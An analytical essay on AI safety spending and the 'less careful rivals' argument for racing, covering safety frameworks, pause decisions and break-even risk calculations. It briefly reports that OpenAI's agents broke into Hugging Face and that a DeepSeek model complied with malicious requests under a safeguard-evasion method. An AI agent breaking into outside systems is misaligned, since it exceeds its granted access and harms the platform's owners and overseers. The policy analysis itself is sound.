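Jones later took AI's development for granted and asked how much to spend on making it safer. In the model in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, people face a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. At that value, people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

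Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In his 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. In the main case, the first dollar spent prevents about three dollars' worth of expected deaths. If spending were only a fifth as effective, that dollar would prevent 60 cents' worth, so the best amount would be zero.

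Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines what a regulator can promise without that measurement. In its main scenario, the regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1 percent and delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. To stay under the cap, safety research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57. At the assumed productivity, that would take 17 months with all of a laboratory's computing power. Development may last at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

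The scenario's solution is to do the safety research first. Because computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts development a year late can follow its original path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the scenario's full-speed benchmark. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The catastrophe figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements.

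### The models compared

The last column gives the effect on early adoption of expecting to learn, compared with expecting no news.

| Model | What is irreversible | How information arrives | Which way learning pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Use of the technology in some sectors, once a disaster strikes | With time | No effect on today's adoption; good news speeds up later adoption |
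| Gans, reversible adoption | Nothing | Through use | Toward faster adoption |
| Gans, irreversible adoption | All adoption | Through use | Slower for optimists, faster for mild pessimists |
| Gans, laboratory learning | All adoption | With time | Slower for optimists, no effect for pessimists |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Every increase in scale | With time and through use | Either way, depending on which source teaches more |
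| Jones, on adoption | Extinction | No learning | – |
| Jones, on safety spending | Extinction | No learning | – |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Extinction | No learning | – |
| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | Loss of control over AI | None before the regulator sets the rules | – |

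## If careful developers hold back, is their lead lost for good?

Nearly all the models so far have a single planner who decides when AI arrives or how fast it spreads. In reality, several American and Chinese companies are developing advanced AI, and a company that holds back cannot make the others wait. Many developers give this as a reason to keep going. If they are right, holding back also causes an irreversible loss, because the lead passes to somebody less careful.

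### The argument from less careful rivals

The argument starts from the claim that other companies or countries will build advanced AI whatever careful developers do. Whoever leads will have the most influence over safety practices, regulation and how people use the technology, and a developer that loses the lead cannot get it back. A careful developer that holds back therefore gives up that influence for good and leaves the most dangerous stage of the work to others.

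Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused and others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies could end up deciding how fast everyone moves, while the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

People also apply the argument to countries. Amodei (2025) and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States must lead in AI and needs strong export controls to stay ahead of China. JD Vance, the US vice president, asked in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 whether China would pause too if the United States did. By November 2026 Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, but he still rejected a halt. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier,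 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

### Would others build it anyway?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a paper on competition with China, put the best US models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. With a gap that small, Chinese companies would probably catch up during a one-year US pause if they kept their present pace.

However, Chinese companies might not keep up their pace. Anthropic itself attributes it largely to American technology. According to the paper, these companies smuggle in American chips or rent them in other countries, and they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect US models' answers and train their own models to imitate them (distillation). If US companies stopped building stronger models, Chinese companies would have nothing stronger to imitate. Their excellent researchers would probably still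 build stronger models eventually, but more slowly. The claim that others will build the technology anyway is therefore more convincing than the claim that they will build it just as soon.

China also has much less computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. That comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for US companies, and the American chips that Chinese companies get. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. A US pause in training would leave this advantage mostly intact, as long as export controls stayed in place.

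### How much influence comes with the lead?

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to adopt them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

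Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of one company's practice spreading. Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. Anthropic's example may not be the only cause, because the British government was also asking companies for safety policies in the fall of 2023.

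But OpenAI, not Anthropic, had the most capable model in 2023, so the example suggests that a company can influence its rivals without leading. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession against him, arguing that a company has less reason to race for first if it can improve its rivals' practices from second place.

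### Lost for good, or costly to regain?

Leads among US companies are short. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company can also pause for a while and remain competitive. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

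These are gaps of weeks or months, and a year might be harder to make up. If everyone progressed at the same speed, a company that stopped for a year would stay a year behind forever. But followers can often move faster than leaders by copying what already works, as the Chinese companies have done.

The faster AI progresses, the further behind a given delay leaves a company. In an illustration from Anthropic's policy, better algorithms and more computing power together multiply effective computing power by nine each year. At that pace, a company six months behind has a third of the leader's effective computing power. If the pace doubled, effective computing power would grow 81-fold a year, and a company six months behind would have only a ninth of the leader's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly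 because AI now helps to build its successors. Companies that fall behind may therefore find it harder to catch up than they have so far.

Anthropic's paper on China expects the competition to continue without a permanent winner, and warns that calling it a "race" falsely implies a finish line. But it also describes a limited window in which the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

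The evidence so far fits a lead that is hard to regain but not lost for good. Under the rule from the abatement example, only part of the cost of holding back is then sunk. The permanent loss would come from what a rival did while ahead, such as causing a catastrophe or using AI to make a dictatorship impossible to remove. Losing the lead for one year could have permanent effects if someone built the first superintelligence that year.

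### What safety frameworks say about rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

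The July 2026 version lists three situations in which competitors' actions determine what Anthropic must do. "Highly capable" models here are those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
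| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a less careful competitor close behind, which is the case the argument is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to. If it goes ahead mainly because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

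The commitments to delay may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this on the progress it expects, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. But the conditions for delay are demanding. When the leading US companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

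The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that such a system exists, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This condition limits how far standards can fall, but if several companies had the same rule, each could still lower its safeguards close to the level of the least careful developer.

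### Slowing down alone

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in November 2026 that they might slow down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

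Six days later, Amodei gave details. Lotz reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment work. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

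Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay achieves much less. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

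The two men are measuring different things. A company that releases a model late can lose customers even if its research hardly slows down. But if Lifland's estimate is about right, the delay shortened Anthropic's research lead by only a few days, so it is weak evidence that careful companies can take long pauses without falling too far behind.

### When is holding back worth the risk?

A simple calculation shows how large a lead a careful developer can afford to lose. Suppose the first company to build superintelligence decides the outcome. If the careful developer gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is $p$ if it goes ahead now and $q$ if it first spends a year on safety. If a rival gets there first, the chance is $r$. The rival's chance of being first is $a$ if the careful developer goes ahead and $b$ if it holds back. The total risk is then

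$$\text{go ahead: } (1-a)p+ar \qquad\qquad \text{hold back: } (1-b)q+br$$

When $r$ is greater than $q$, holding back lowers the total risk if

$$b-a<\frac{(1-a)(p-q)}{r-q}$$

In an invented example, the careful developer's own risk is 10 percent if it goes ahead now and 6 percent if it waits a year. The rival's risk is 20 percent, and the rival has a 20 percent chance of being first if nobody pauses. The total risk of going ahead is then 12 percent. Waiting lowers the total as long as it doesn't raise the rival's chance of being first above about 43 percent.

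The table gives this break-even chance for other values. It keeps the careful developer's present risk at 10 percent and the rival's initial chance of being first at 20 percent.

| Careful developer's risk after a year | Rival's risk 12% | Rival's risk 20% | Rival's risk 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 60% | 33% | 25% |
| 6% | 73% | 43% | 29% |
| 3% | 82% | 53% | 35% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than the careful developer is *today*, holding back never raises the risk, even if it guarantees that the rival wins. The argument for going ahead works only if the rival is clearly more dangerous than the careful developer is now, not just more dangerous than the developer would be after another year of work.

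The size of the lead matters too. A developer 18 months ahead can pause for a year without greatly raising $b$. If the race is nearly even and the rival already has a 45 percent chance of being first, then with the original risks that chance can rise only to 61 percent before holding back becomes the worse choice. Pausing alone for a year would probably raise it above 61 percent, though pausing for a few weeks might not. This supports the approach in Anthropic's policy of delaying for as long as the lead lasts, but that approach offers little to a company without a lead.

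Amodei's fear of authoritarian states fits into $r$, which can include the risk of permanent repression as well as of an accident. Unlike Bostrom's timing models, the calculation leaves out deaths during the delay.

### Every company can make the same argument

Each company judges for itself whether the others are "less careful." Suppose two companies are equally likely to be first. Each estimates its own risk at 10 percent now and 6 percent after a year of safety work, and the other's at 20 percent now and 12 percent after a year. If only one holds back, the other has a 90 percent chance of being first. The table compares the total risk each company estimates with the true risk if both are equally careful, at 10 percent now and 6 percent after a year.

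| | As each company sees it | If both are equally careful |
|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | 15% | 10% |
| It holds back alone | 18.6% | 9.6% |
| Both hold back | 9% | 6% |

Each company concludes that it would be irresponsible to hold back alone, so both go ahead. If they are wrong about what the other would do, they accept a risk of 10 percent when it could have been 6 percent. The risk would have been slightly lower even if only one had paused.

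Some evidence of how careful companies are doesn't depend on their opinions of each other. Anthropic cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for US models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse, but they are weaker evidence of whether a company can keep control of a superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do. Differences among US companies are harder to establish. Amodei warns against dismissing the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's failure alone, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

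Staying in front can also increase the danger. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race to the top leads others to race toward superintelligence. Distillation makes this worse because each advance by a careful company gives less careful ones a better model to copy. The leader is also the first to encounter new dangers. Mills notes that the models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased.

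In the example, suppose that competition from the careful developer makes the rival rush, raising the rival's risk from 20 to 25 percent. The total risk of going ahead now is then 13 percent instead of 12. If the rival would return to 20 percent once the pressure eased, the break-even chance rises from 43 to 50 percent.

Anthropic's paper on China starts from a similar concern but argues that a large US lead would be safer, because a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models with fewer precautions. This may be true, but it matters how the US gets the lead. Export controls can widen the gap by slowing China down, without any US company having to build faster.

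### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took the objections further in October 2026 with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He doesn't expect well-meaning leaders to solve the problem. In a talk quoted on CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said that even companies led by people of goodwill race because "it's a question of survival", and he concluded that the public must make rules that apply to all of them.

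The usual case for staying is that if a careful researcher leaves, the company will hire someone who cares less. This is the argument from less careful rivals applied to individuals. Whether it is persuasive depends on the researcher's job. If someone who makes models safer leaves, the company's own risk, $p$, may rise without its work slowing at all. If the researcher mainly makes models more capable, leaving may slow the company a little, and a replacement's attitude to safety matters less.

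Staff can also use their position to press for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Their jobs probably gave the statement more weight than it would have had from outsiders.

Amodei's account of recruitment partly supports Bengio. If companies change their practices because a few candidates turn them down, they should also notice when valued employees resign. One resignation may achieve little, but a company that expected many would have a stronger reason to slow down.

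### Holding back together

In the two-company example, each company prefers a joint pause to every other outcome, even though it distrusts the other. If the other company holds back, each estimates the risk of catastrophe at 10.2 percent if it goes ahead and 9 percent if it holds back too. So a company that cared only about avoiding catastrophe, and knew the other was keeping its word, would not want to cheat. This makes the problem easier than the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. But companies also care about profit and power, which can turn the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

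In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also warns that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic says a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

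OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In June 2026 it called for an international organization that could help slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. A developer that worries about losing its lead to less careful rivals can consistently support a joint slowdown while continuing to race, but this approach has so far done little to slow development.

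Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help where the law makes this difficult. He also wants those countries' governments to seek an understanding with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

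Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long safety work will take. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for might be long enough for the United States to do the work without China's agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any lead either of them considers realistic. If he is right, the United States would need an agreement with China.
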